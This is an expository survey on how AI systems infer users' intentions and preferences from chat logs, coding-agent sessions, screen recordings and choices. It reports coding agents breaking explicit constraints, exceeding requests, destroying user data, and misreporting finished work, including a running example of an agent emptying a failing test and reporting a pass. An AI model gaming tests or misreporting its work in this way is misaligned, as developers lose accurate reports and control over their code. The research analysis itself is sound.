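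A classifier can describe a large log accurately while getting many individual conversations wrong. Suppose that 30% of a million conversations are about programming, and that a classifier recognises 90% of these but also wrongly gives the label to 5% of the others. It would label 30.5% of the conversations as programming, which is close to the true share because the 30,000 programming conversations it misses are largely offset by the 35,000 others it mislabels.

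Even the right label wouldn't be enough for the agent to determine what to do about the failing test, because "debugging" describes the developer's request whether she wants a bug fixed, a test updated or a clean run before the release.

Follow-up messages give more detail about what users want. Mysore, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild*, studied about 250,000 writing sessions from Bing Copilot and 68,000 from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They selected sessions in English with at least two user messages, so people who left after one answer aren't in the data. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to sort the follow-ups into types, such as restating the request, asking a question about the text or changing its style. They then looked for types that tended to occur together and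 found seven patterns that explained 80% to 85% of the variation between sessions. Most of the patterns corresponded to a single type of follow-up.

Users can make the same follow-up request for different reasons. Those who wanted something catchy, such as a product name or an email subject line, often asked for more output because they were brainstorming. One user, for example, asked for ten more subject lines. Users who were writing scripts or inventing characters also tended to ask for more, but mostly because they were building a long text piece by piece. A request for more can therefore be a request for alternatives or for the next part of a text. The kind of document helps a system guess which, though some of the people inventing characters were brainstorming too.

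The common follow-ups, such as restating or expanding the request, appeared in 18% to 30% of sessions. Explicit praise, complaints and polite remarks that signalled satisfaction were much rarer, at 1% to 5%. People restate a request when the assistant has misunderstood it, but also when seeing a draft has changed what they want, so this more common signal is not reliable evidence of a misunderstanding. "No, I meant a *formal* letter" shows that the assistant misread the request. "Make it formal" might show this too, or the user might not have thought about the tone until she saw the draft. Mysore and colleagues had no access to the users, so they could not ask which explanation was right.

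### How developers tell models to read requests

AI companies also give their models general guidance on how far to look beyond a user's words. In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave and which it uses in training. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic calls this document the final authority on Claude's behaviour. Anthropic says in the constitution that it wants Claude's help to reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions", and that being helpful doesn't mean "naive instruction-following" or pleasing the user.

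That phrase combines two of the six kinds of goal, which can conflict. For example, the developer may intend a quick fix when it would be in her interest to do some of the debugging. Anthropic also wants Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them, which suggests that Claude should fix the test and perhaps offer to explain the fault.

Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, because following a rule can lead to bad results when it no longer serves its purpose. The company accepts that this makes Claude less predictable. Judgement should stop Claude from deleting the test's contents, but it also gives Claude more room to wrongly assume it knows what the developer meant.

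OpenAI relies more on levels of authority and agreed limits. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, explains that models should follow the "letter and spirit" of higher-authority instructions when instructions conflict. OpenAI expects agents to fill in details the user left out, while carefully controlling side effects. Under principles OpenAI added in September 2025, an agent should act only within a scope the user has agreed to, explicitly or implicitly. It should also prefer reversible actions and disclose any that can't be undone. The latest update, from 18 August 2026, clarifies how models should handle false premises, which would matter if the developer asked for a fix to a bug that didn't exist.

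By either company's standards, emptying the test would be a failure. But telling a model to serve the user's intention doesn't give it more evidence of that intention. Anthropic also warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call OpenAI's document a "north star" and present tests of how well models follow it. A model could do well on tests like these and still misread the developer if her messages left out the fact that mattered.

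### Why agreement isn't enough

Researchers often check an inferred intention by asking several people or models to read the same conversation and seeing whether they agree. Suppose ten annotators see only the message "make the failing test pass", and all conclude that the developer wants a bug fixed because most people would mean that. If 70% of the people who type this want a bug fixed, the annotators will agree every time and be wrong 30% of the time. Adding annotators wouldn't help, since they would all be missing the same information. Cohen's kappa wouldn't expose the problem either, because it corrects for agreement by chance, and these annotators don't agree by chance.

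Language models may share even more assumptions than people do, since they learn from much of the same text. Microsoft reports extensive human evaluation of TnT-LLM, but its chart of how accurately the system identified intent is labeled "GPT-4 evaluation". GPT-4 also powered the version of TnT-LLM that scored best, so it may have marked its own mistakes as correct.

Simulated users solve part of the problem, because the researchers know what each user is supposed to want. Ma and colleagues compared a language-model judge with human raters given the same instructions and user profiles. Their scores for the final carts and actions correlated at 0.99 on part of the grocery task and 0.85 on part of the robot task. This is good evidence that the judge could assess whether a result fitted a written profile. It doesn't show that GOOD would correctly infer the goals of real people, who may express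 themselves less clearly than simulated users. In the early version, a language model wrote the user's lines, and GOOD also used a language model to calculate how likely those lines were. If both models misrepresent how people talk in the same way, such a test won't reveal it.

Microsoft had a better check for a related question, whether users were satisfied, because it used Copilot conversations in which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. In its method, called SPUR, a language model learns from examples how users express satisfaction and frustration, then scores new conversations. SPUR reached a weighted F1 score of 77.4, where 100 would mean matching every user's verdict. GPT-4 without the examples reached 74.1. A reward model, the part of reinforcement learning from human feedback that predicts people's choices, reached 17.8.

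Microsoft's explanation is that reward models usually learn from other people's feedback, which may differ from the user's. This is plausible, but guessing at random would score around 50 or higher, so differences in taste probably don't fully explain the result. The researchers may also have had trouble converting the model's scores into a label of satisfied or dissatisfied.

A thumbs up is only evidence of satisfaction. If the agent deletes the test's contents and reports that everything passes, the developer may well click thumbs up because she hasn't yet looked at what it did. A more direct check would be to ask her what she wants before the agent starts, hide her answer from the system, and compare it with the goal the system infers.

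## Instructions and intentions in coding sessions

Researchers who study large numbers of past coding sessions had no chance to ask the developers beforehand what they wanted, so they look for complaints. If a developer writes "No, put it back and fix the bug," the agent probably did something she didn't want. Tang and colleagues used this method in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (May 2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions that they describe as the first large-scale study of its kind.

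### Where the sessions came from

The study combined two public collections. For the first, the researchers searched GitHub for files saved by SpecStory, a tool that stores a developer's chats with an agent as text files inside the project. They collected 14,789 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026. They added 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat, which Baumann and colleagues assembled. The sessions came from 1,639 projects, and no project appeared in both collections.

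All the developers in this sample used a logging tool and made their logs public, so the sample isn't random, and private company projects are largely missing. Many of the projects were also small. In *Programming by Chat*, which used an earlier set of SpecStory files, Tang and colleagues found that 67.3% of projects had a single contributor.

About 12,200 of the sessions took place in a code editor such as Cursor, where developers tend to work closely with the agent. The other 8,300 or so used the command line, where developers more often hand a whole task to an agent such as Claude Code.

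### How the researchers found failures

GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, processed each session as a whole, because a complaint in the eighth message may only make sense given an instruction in the third. For every failure, it had to describe what the developer was trying to do, quote the conversation, and classify the failure as the agent not following an instruction, not grasping an intention, or both.

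This produced 29,896 episodes, many of them doubtful, so the researchers had GPT-5.4 check each description against its quotes. It rejected 46% of them, leaving 16,118. In over a third of the rejected episodes, the agent was described as not doing something that it might have done outside the visible chat. In another fifth, or about 2,700, it was described as misreading an intention although the developer hadn't objected. Those descriptions were probably based on the model's own idea of what the developer should want.

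The expert review described earlier, which judged 93% of episodes genuine, covered only those that passed this check. To see how much the model had missed, annotators rated its results for 30 sessions from 0 (it missed valid episodes) to 2 (it found them all), and the average was 1.77. These ratings only measure how well the model found failures visible in the log.

GPT-5.4 also labelled each episode's type, cause, damage and resolution. On 100 episodes that two researchers had labelled, it matched their agreed answer 84% of the time for type, 72% for cause and 64% for severity of damage, so the figures for type are more reliable than those for cause or damage. When the researchers ran 500 sessions through Claude Opus 4.8, it found 362 episodes, compared with 340 for GPT-5.4, with a similar mix of types.

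### What went wrong

Some episodes involved more than one type of failure, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Type of failure | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | Kept asking for confirmation after the developer told it not to |
| Misread the developer's intent | 26.95% | Added endless scrolling when asked for pagination |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | Said a feature was complete when it still produced an error |
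| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | Added a test that expected the wrong year |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | Blamed old settings for errors in the current files |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | Changed a slide's layout when asked why it was landscape |
| Ran a command incorrectly | 2.87% | Joined two commands in a way the developer's system didn't accept |

Most of these are not failures to infer a goal. If the developer writes "Don't change any public functions" and the agent changes one, it has failed to follow an explicit instruction. By the study's definition, an agent that writes faulty code has understood the request but carried it out badly. Better goal inference would mainly help with misread intentions and with some of the cases where the agent did too much, since 39% of those also involved a misread intention.

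In 44% of the episodes where the agent misread the developer's intention, the developer had left out something important. One developer asked, "could we paginate?" The agent made the page load more items as the user scrolled, and the developer then asked how to get to the next page. According to the study, the developer probably wanted page controls. That is plausible, but the developer never said so and may not have thought about the choice until they saw the scrolling version.

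Broken constraints made up a larger share of episodes on the command line (49%) than in editors (32%), while faulty code made up a larger share in editors (23%) than on the command line (8%). Developers also reported failures more often in editors, about once every 8 messages compared with once every 20 on the command line. Editor-based agents may fail more often per message, or developers may notice more failures when they follow the work closely. Tang and colleagues warn that the settings also differed in which agents people used and what they asked for.

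Between February 2025 and April 2026, failures per message fell, but broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the failures. The researchers found that the mix shifted in the same direction within each setting, but they report the fall in the overall rate only for both settings combined. Command-line sessions had fewer failures per message and became more common, which may explain some of the fall.

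Misread intentions also became a smaller share of failures overall, but that share did not fall significantly within either setting, so this is weak evidence that agents got better at understanding intentions relative to other skills.

### What the failures cost

In 90.50% of episodes, the failure made the developer do extra work or trust the agent less, but didn't damage the project. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to undo. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these, a developer reported that the agent's changes to a login system had destroyed user data. These figures cover only what was visible in the conversation.

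Few episodes had a visible resolution. Among the 1,504 that did, the agent fixed the problem after a complaint in 91.49%, the developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%. Tang and colleagues conclude that safety currently depends heavily on developers watching for mistakes. This may well be true, but their method of detecting failures exaggerates it, because when an agent fixes its own mistake before the developer objects, there is usually no complaint and therefore no episode to count.

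### Why the study stops at intentions

Tang and colleagues studied only instructions and intentions, which they call the "most proximal" goals, because they doubted that chat logs were enough to judge the other four. Their results give some support for this caution. In about 590 of the rejected episodes, the model criticised how the agent worked, for example for not asking first, when the developer had expressed no such preference. A model inferring desires or values would have even more opportunity to substitute its own views.

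However, their reason doesn't fully justify excluding all four. Intentions are no more directly visible than preferences, and the study includes intentions because complaints can reveal them. Complaints can reveal other goals too. One developer in *Programming by Chat* asked, "Why aren't you following @user-preferences.mdc right now?", referring to a file of standing preferences. This can reasonably be counted as a broken instruction, but it is also evidence of a preference. A complaint can also state a moral value outright, as the developer's remark about misleading her team did.

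A stronger argument for the study's choice is that developers can judge some goals sooner than others. A developer can often tell within minutes whether the agent did what she meant. It takes several sessions to see whether she has a lasting preference, and it might take months to find out whether relying on the agent has weakened her debugging skills. She wouldn't complain about that loss during the session because she wouldn't know about it yet. The case for exclusion is therefore strong for interests and for desires that depend on information she lacks, but weaker for preferences and stated values.

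### Misreadings that developers don't mention

The study counts a failure only when the developer pushes back in the conversation, so it misses silent rejections and direct edits to the code.

As a hypothetical example, if agents misread 100 intentions and developers object to 40 of the misreadings, only those 40 are visible in the log, and the true count is 2.5 times as high. In general, the true count is the visible count divided by the share of misreadings that developers object to.

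The undercount can also distort comparisons. Suppose agents misread 100 intentions and broke 100 explicit constraints, and developers objected to 40 of the misreadings and 80 of the broken constraints. The log would show twice as many broken constraints as misread intentions, even though the two were equally common. Broken constraints may top Tang and colleagues' list partly because developers are more likely to object to them.

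The same problem affects trends. If developers checked less of the code, the share of misreadings they object to could fall from, say, 40% to 30%, and the visible count would drop by a quarter without any improvement in the agents. Baumann and colleagues found that the share of sessions in which an agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code grew from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. But developers pushed back about as often in these sessions as in others, so there is no clear sign yet that delegating more makes them object less.

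Neither study measures how often developers stay silent about a misreading. The closest evidence comes from general chatbot use. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used language models to examine 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The models found a failure in 63% of the conversations, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. One of the most common patterns was the "silent mismatch", a plausible answer that addresses a different goal from the user's.

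The 79% figure is probably too high for coding sessions. Most of the conversations had only one user message, so the user had no chance to complain about the response. Among longer conversations, the share of hidden failures was 50%. Of the ten most common subjects, software development had the strongest association with visible failures, perhaps because developers can run the code and see that it doesn't work.

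Failures are also hard to identify when the user hasn't complained, because a model has to infer what the user wanted. Tang and colleagues threw out about 2,700 claims that relied on such inferences, so their method misses real failures, while the method in *Invisible Failures* may count failures that the user wouldn't recognise.

A system that learns only from complaints will learn more about the users who complain, and multiplying every count by the same number would be a risky way to correct for those who stay silent. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) sorted about 21,000 conversations by how skilfully the user worked with the AI. The share of failures that were hidden was 22% for the most skilled users and 86% for the least skilled. To recover the true count, a researcher would have to multiply visible failures by about 1.3 for the first group and 7 for the second. Part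 of this gap is built into the measure, since users scored as more skilled if they questioned and refined the AI's answers.

Whole sessions can also be missing from the logs. SWE-chat doesn't capture sessions in which the developer abandons all of the agent's work. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to score the captured sessions, which averaged 73.2 out of 100. They calculate that if the missing sessions made up 20% of all sessions and deserved a score of zero, the true average would be 58.6. *AgentLogs* (2026) reduces this bias by collecting public sessions from GitHub's cloud agents whether or not the developer saved the work. It also describes a Microsoft study of 13.5 million conversations, but Microsoft released only totals, so outsiders can't examine what the users objected to.

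### When a developer changes her mind

A complaint can also make it look as if the agent misread the developer when she has only changed her mind. Suppose she asks the agent to update the invoice test to expect totals without tax, and it does. She then decides that customers would find the result confusing and writes, "No, put the tax back in."

This error partly offsets the undercount. In the invented example, if 10 changes of mind are counted with the 40 genuine objections, the log appears to contain 50 misreadings. Multiplying by 2.5 then gives 125, although the true number is still 100.

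Developers sometimes change direction. *Programming by Chat* found that 7.21% of messages redirected an assistant whose output ran but missed what the developer wanted. It traced developers' repeated revisions both to assistants diverging from the request and to requirements that changed during the work. Baumann and colleagues classified the user as a "mind changer" in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code and in 8.0% of other sessions. One user wanted to hide a command, then decided to remove it. The label applied only when changing direction was the user's main pattern, so these two percentages leave out many smaller changes.

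Tang and colleagues had eight standard reasons for rejecting a doubtful episode, but the developer changing her mind was not one of them. The model that rejected episodes was also given only the quotes chosen in the first pass, so it could miss an earlier message showing that the agent had been right at the time. The experts' review suggests that obvious mistakes of this kind are uncommon. But when a developer gives no explanation, even an expert may be unable to tell a new wish from an old one she expressed badly.

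The definition of pushback greatly affects the results. Baumann and colleagues found pushback on about 46% of prompts in Claude Code sessions, whereas Tang and colleagues, using some sessions from the same collection, found about one failure for every 20 messages on the command line. Baumann and colleagues told their classifier to include changes of requirements, such as "on second thought, skip the tests". Tang and colleagues kept only problems that had materially delayed the work. A single failure can also provoke several complaints.

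Some of the difference may be classification error, since the model Baumann and colleagues used to identify pushback agreed with human labels on only 79 of 100 prompts. Their higher figure also doesn't mean that almost half of the agents' work failed, since 87.5% of sessions in the same collection received a success score of at least 50 out of 100. Much of the pushback was probably ordinary steering as developers worked out the details.

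Objections to a plan are easier to interpret than objections to finished code. Some agents present a plan before they edit anything. Baumann and colleagues found that presenting a finished plan was the agent's last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns, although it made up only 0.1% of all actions. An objection at this stage can't be about faulty code, because the agent hasn't written any. The developer may still have changed her mind after reading the plan, but she has had less time and less new information than she would after seeing finished code.

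### Evidence from outside the conversation

Repository history, the record of saved changes to a project, can reveal some silent rejections. Baumann and colleagues found that people deleted 29.8% of agent-written code before saving their work. The researchers checked 100 deletions by hand, and in 92 of them the code didn't reappear in the saved version in any form, so most were real rejections rather than code the developer had moved elsewhere.

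The history doesn't show why she deleted it. She may have found a bug, wanted something else from the start or changed her mind. Baumann and colleagues could clearly match only 47.7% of sessions to saved changes. Code that survives also isn't necessarily what the developer wanted. Developers kept 65.0% of the code when the agent wrote almost everything, against 55.9% when they shared the writing with it, which could mean that the code suited them better or that they checked it less carefully.

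Test results would help separate faulty code from misread intentions. If the tests that existed before the session all pass and the developer still objects, it is more likely that the agent misread her or that she changed her mind. Tests the agent wrote are weaker evidence because they reflect its understanding of the task. Tang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause of about half the faulty-code episodes, and test results together with saved copies of the project would probably settle some of these.

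To distinguish a misreading from a change of mind, researchers would usually have to ask the developer. But people forget what they wanted or describe it in a way that makes them look good. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) describes an experiment by Becker and colleagues in which developers using Cursor estimated that it had made them 20% more productive, although their tasks had taken 19% longer. The experiment was about speed, not goals, but it is a good reason to be careful with developers' later accounts of a session.

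A short question soon after the session would be better than an interview months later. Researchers could ask, "Did the agent misunderstand you, or did you change your mind?" They would also need to ask developers who hadn't complained, to find out how many misreadings don't show up in the log. Suppose the survey found 50 misread intentions, and the developers had objected to 20 of them in the chat. That would again suggest multiplying the number of misreadings visible in the log by 2.5, but with so few cases the right multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from 1.9 to 3.6.

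## Intentions inferred from activity on the screen

A recording of the developer's screen would show the silent corrections missing from her chat with the agent, as well as what she read first and which menus she searched. Inferring her goal from these actions is harder. Researchers have worked on that problem for more than thirty years, mostly by studying people using everyday software.

### Watching people use Excel

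Microsoft began its Lumière project in 1993 to infer what help people needed with its office programs. The researchers first tested whether human experts could do it. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes how people worked on spreadsheet tasks while experts, who did not know what the tasks were, watched their screens from another room and typed advice. The experts could identify goals this way, but they were usually unsure, and some goals only became clear after a period of confusion. Users took bad advice seriously and began trying out the features it mentioned, which convinced the expert that the guess had been right and led to more advice of the same kind.

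The researchers then built a Bayesian network, a model that links a user's possible needs to the clues each need tends to produce. The clues included searching through several menus, pausing after a burst of activity and undoing a recent action. In an invented example, one user in five needs help at a given moment, and a user who needs help is three times as likely to pause as one who doesn't. A pause raises the probability that she needs help from 20% to 43%. If she has also been searching through menus, which is four times as likely when someone needs help, the probability rises to 75%. This calculation assumes that the two clues are independent once we know whether she needs help.

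The Excel prototype covered about 40 problems. It gave a clue less weight as the user moved on to other things, and it combined her actions with the words of any question she typed. When the probability that she wanted help passed a threshold she had set, it offered help in a small window.

Microsoft released a simpler version in 1997 as the Office Assistant, best known for its animated paperclip. The assistant covered thousands of goals, but it kept no lasting profile of the user and considered only a few recent actions, which it ignored when the user typed a question. It showed its inferred suggestions only when the user asked for help, so the released product did little to test the original idea.

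### From screenshots to a stated goal

Lumière could only choose from needs its designers had listed. Newer systems use language models that accept images as well as text and can describe almost any goal in a sentence.

The system first records the user's actions, usually with screenshots. Consecutive screenshots are often nearly identical, so Coco, the desktop assistant in *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026), drops those that differ too little from the last one it kept. A model then describes each step in words, for example "on the invoice settings page, the user turned off tax". Finally, a model combines the steps into a goal. *SummAct* (2024) groups actions into sub-goals and then writes one sentence that covers them all.

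Models tend to guess the user's goal too early. In *Small Models, Big Results* (2025), a model asked to include the user's intent in its description of each step speculated so much that it could spoil the final summary. The researchers therefore gave the model a separate field for "speculative intent" and discarded its contents. The system then infers the goal from the whole sequence of steps, without relying on early guesses.

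To check whether an inferred goal is right, researchers need a record of the user's actual goal and a rule for deciding when two descriptions mean the same thing.

### When two descriptions of a goal match

Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues at Google (2025), in *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories*, used recordings of people carrying out written tasks on websites and Android phones. Other groups had made these recordings to train and test agents that do such tasks. Each person's goal was therefore already known, so the researchers hid the written task and asked models to recover it from the recording.

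Goal A satisfies goal B if every reasonable way of completing A also completes B. Buying the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh satisfies the goal of buying a train ticket to Edinburgh, but not the other way round. If T(A) is the set of reasonable sessions that complete A, then A satisfies B when T(A) ⊆ T(B). Two descriptions match when each satisfies the other, so that T(A) = T(B), and they match partially when only one does. Whether two descriptions match can depend on the website. For example, "Find a large dining table" matches "find a dining table for 10–12 people" if the site classifies tables of that size as large.

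| Who described the goal | Full match on websites | Full match on Android |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 76% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58% | 57% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 59% |

These models date from spring 2024, so the gap between models and people may have since narrowed or closed. The human results come from only two people, who each described 50 sessions of each type.

Even so, the human results show a problem that better models won't remove. On Android, the two people's descriptions matched each other 94% of the time but matched the recorded task only 76% of the time. In some sessions, for example, the task was to turn Wi-Fi on when it was already on. The recording showed someone opening the Wi-Fi settings, so people concluded that the goal was to view the settings. In a web session, the task was to book a truck with 12-inch wheels. The only such truck was also the cheapest, so both people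 assumed the user cared about the price.

Models also inferred goals that were too specific. If a user who wanted recent news about Apple stock clicked on a particular article, a model might conclude that she had set out to read that article. She couldn't have known about it beforehand, but the model had seen the whole session and mistook its outcome for her original goal.

The recordings were also tidier than ordinary computer use. Berkovitch and colleagues assumed that each session achieved its goal. They checked a sample by hand and removed 17% of its Android sessions and about 5% of its web sessions as faulty. *PIRA-Bench* (2026) describes real screen activity as a mixture of noisy browsing, meaningless actions and several tasks at once.

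### Users who think aloud

For *GUIDE* (2026), Yang, Yu and colleagues recorded people who were still working out what they wanted. They asked 54 novices to do open-ended tasks, such as designing a poster for a music festival, in ten programs including Photoshop, PowerPoint and Excel. The 120 recordings total 67.5 hours. Participants said what they were thinking as they worked. Models then saw 32 still images from each short clip, without sound, and answered four questions.

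| Question | Best score | Model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of nine states is the user in, such as planning or frustration? | 44.6% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% |
| Which of four goals is the user pursuing? | 71.4% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25% |
| Does the user need help? | 69.8% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% |
| Which of four kinds of help does the user need? | 55.0% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25% |

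Models did best at identifying goals, but the multiple-choice format made this easier. When they had to choose the right goal over every wrong one in separate comparisons, the best score fell to 65.4%. A real assistant also has no list that is sure to contain the right answer. The 69.8% for detecting a need for help is only slightly better than a model would score by always answering "yes", because the user needed help in 66% of the clips. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, and later models may do better on all four questions.

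Thinking aloud is a better check than an annotator's guess because it adds evidence that isn't on the screen. An annotator who watches the truck booking has the same information as the model and may make the same mistake about the price. A user who was thinking aloud might have said, "I need the one with 12-inch wheels." Because she would have said it during the session, the check wouldn't depend on her memory, as a later interview would.

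But people don't say everything they think. Narration covers only 78% of the footage in GUIDE, and people can only report reasons they are aware of. Explaining themselves may also make them work more deliberately than usual. Some remarks refer to an earlier step or a later plan, so someone still has to match the words to the actions.

Yang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft the answers from the narration and video, and people then checked them. Two annotators agreed on 96.1% of the labels for the user's state, but both had first seen the model's label and reasoning, which probably made them more likely to agree. The scores therefore measure how well models match a checked interpretation of what users said.

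Researchers can also ask users to state their intentions during normal use. In *Act2Intention*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) used two months of phone logs from 90 people, who filled in a short statement of their intention when the phone detected that they were switching apps. These were everyday goals that nobody had assigned. However, a short statement leaves out detail, and people sometimes open an app out of habit with no clear purpose. Training models on the resulting benchmark raised their score on one measure of intention understanding by 32 points. The benchmark also includes sequences generated by language models, so part of this gain may come from learning how those models depict phone use.

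### Struggling that looks like progress

GUIDE's models were worst at detecting when users were having trouble. They recognised frustration in 7% of the clips that showed it. They recognised debugging, which here means investigating a problem in any program, in 4% of the clips that showed it. They mistook 39% of the frustration clips and 43% of the debugging clips for confident, purposeful work. In most of their other errors on these clips, they classified the user as exploring options.

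On-screen actions are often ambiguous. A user who moves a picture several times and then puts it back may have compared positions and preferred the first, moved it by mistake, or given up on the layout she wanted. The finished slide is the same in each case. One GUIDE participant designing a sign-up screen said, "Nope, that's not what I wanted to do." Without that remark, the discarded step could easily be mistaken for an experiment.

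The right kind of help depends on the explanation. A user who is comparing layouts may want to be left alone, while someone who has given up may want to know which tool to use. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o which state the user was in, its accuracy at judging whether the user needed help rose from 49.7% to 87.8%. But the label nearly determined the answer, since 415 of the 416 frustrated clips in that test were also labelled as needing help. A working assistant would have to recognise the frustration without being told, which the models could hardly do.

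### Requests that history can complete

Past activity can also help with a request that leaves something out. If someone who always orders the same iced latte from the same app says "get me a coffee", an assistant with access to her history can probably fill in the rest. Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersonalAlign*, divide intentions into three kinds according to how much history can contribute:

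- A "moment" intent is a one-off, so the user has to describe it in full.
- A "preference" intent has come up repeatedly, so the user can give a vague request and leave the details to the assistant.
- A "routine" intent recurs so regularly at particular times or in particular situations that an assistant could suggest it before the user asks.

The researchers used two months of records from 91 Android users, treating the first 80% of each person's records as history and the rest as the test. They measured how similar each later request was to the ten closest earlier ones, and whether those had occurred at similar times and in similar situations. Annotators reviewed the candidates and settled on 775 preferences and 215 routines. For each preference request, they also chose or wrote the vague version they thought the user would most likely give. The users didn't confirm either judgement, so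 the test partly measures whether a system agrees with the annotators about what counts as a habit.

Qwen3-VL, an open model from 2025, reproduced 26.7% of users' steps with the complete request and 20.6% with the vague one. Adding a memory of the user's past requests and actions raised the score for the vague request to 24.0%, recovering a little over half the loss. Grouping past sessions by their actions as well as their wording accounted for 0.7 points of the improvement. The scores are low partly because the test counted a step as wrong if it differed from what the user had done, even if it would have led to the same result.

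### Suggestions nobody asked for

With routines, the assistant has no request to interpret, so it must also decide whether to say anything. Lyu and colleagues added 100 moments when no suggestion was needed. GPT-5.1 made one anyway in 62% of them, and Gemini 3 Pro in 57%. With the memory system, GPT-5.1's rate fell to 49%, and it still made a suggestion in 81.4% of the moments when one was needed.

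The usual summary score, F1, understates this problem. It combines how many suggestions were appropriate with how many opportunities the system caught, and it was 79.7% with the memory system. An assistant that made a suggestion every time would have scored 81.1%, because 215 of the 315 test moments called for one. Such moments are probably much rarer in everyday use. If only one moment in 20 called for a suggestion, the same system would make about 507 suggestions in 1,000 moments, and only 41, or 8%, would come at a suitable time. Some of those would still propose the wrong thing. In the test, a language model judged that only 36.3% of the suggestions matched what the user intended.

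An assistant could improve its timing by learning from the user's reactions. Coco counts a suggestion as a success if the user engages with it and as a failure if she rejects it. It also looks back for signs that it should have offered help, such as the user repeating the same operation. In a week-long study with ten people, its F1 score for offering help at the right time rose from 0.199 to 0.515. Coco could do well on this measure without knowing exactly what the user was trying to achieve.

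Engagement can also mislead Coco, as it misled the Lumière experts. A user who opens an irrelevant suggestion out of curiosity trains Coco to treat that moment as a good one, so she may get more suggestions like it. Horvitz and colleagues pointed out that a system could ask users about their goals. The users' answers would be clearer evidence than a click, but each question would interrupt them again.

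## Preferences inferred from choices, edits and corrections

An intention applies to one request, but a preference is useful to a system only if it also applies to later ones. If a developer deletes the comments from one function, a coding agent learns how she wants that function to look. If she deletes comments every time, the agent could start leaving them out, but it first has to determine whether her edits reflect her taste and, if so, where that taste applies.

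### What else the user might have meant

A log can contain several kinds of evidence about preferences, and each has other explanations.

| What the user does | Preference it might show | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses one of two answers | She favours that style | The other answer had a mistake in it, or she only read the first |
| Edits a draft | She wants future drafts written that way | She was correcting a fact or following her employer's rules |
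| Corrects the system | She dislikes what it did | It broke an instruction, or she changed her mind |
| Repeats a request | She wants a different kind of answer | The system misunderstood her, or her first message was unclear |
| Ends the session | The last answer suited her | She gave up, or had a meeting |

Corrections and repeated requests are common in long conversations. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a website where people compare chatbots. More than half of these messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. But they defined negative feedback broadly, including requests such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", which may be a new wish rather than a complaint.

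Feedback is also hard to detect automatically. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to find the feedback in these conversations, it identified only 36% of the messages that people had labelled as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback. Newer models may do better, but any system that collects feedback this way will probably miss some.

Users who say nothing are even harder to learn from. In *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) point out that people often leave or copy the answer without replying. Their method discards sessions with no follow-up message, so it learns nothing from users who were pleased or annoyed but didn't say so.

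### Fitting a score to choices

A system with a record of many choices between pairs of answers can summarise the choices by giving each kind of answer a score. The noisy-choice formula then converts the difference between two scores into the probability that the user picks one kind of answer over the other.

Suppose that a user picks a small patch over a commented patch 8 times in 10, and a commented patch over a full rewrite 6 times in 10. The system can work out the scores like this:

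1. Set the score of the commented patch to 0, because only the differences between scores matter.
2. The odds in favour of the small patch are 8 to 2, so its score is ln 4, or 1.39.
3. The odds against the rewrite are 6 to 4, so its score is −ln 1.5, or −0.41.
4. The small patch is therefore 1.80 ahead of the rewrite, and the formula predicts that the user would choose it 86% of the time.

The system has now predicted the result of a comparison it has never seen. If the user instead splits evenly between small patches and rewrites, no three scores will reproduce all her choices. The system would then find the scores that make the whole set of choices most probable, and the poor fit would suggest that she doesn't have one fixed ranking.

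Reward models use the same idea, but a neural network calculates the score from the text, so the model can score answers that nobody has compared. After each choice, training raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the score of the other one. The adjustment is proportional to the predicted chance that the other answer would be chosen, so it is about six times as large when the chosen answer had a 14% chance as when it had an 86% chance.

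The score reflects everything that influenced the user's choices. If the user avoided rewrites because they often contained bugs, rewrites get a low score, and the system may keep avoiding them even after a better model stops introducing such bugs.

### One developer, two contexts

Suppose a developer chooses between terse code and longer code with descriptive names and comments. She chooses terse code 9 times out of 10 for her private scripts, but only 2 times out of 10 for code she shares with colleagues. Across all 20 choices, she picks terse code 11 times, which gives it a log-odds score of 0.20 over longer code and looks close to indifference. But the separate scores are 2.20 for private scripts and −1.39 for shared code, so she has a clear preference in each case.

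A system that always guessed "terse" would have predicted 11 of these 20 choices correctly, while one that guessed "terse" for private scripts and "longer" for shared code would have predicted 17 correctly.

The pooled figure also depends on what she is working on. If four-fifths of her choices were about private scripts, she would choose terse code 76% of the time overall. If she then moved to a job where four-fifths were about shared code, that figure would fall to 34%. A system that used only the pooled figure would mistake this change in her work for a change in her taste.

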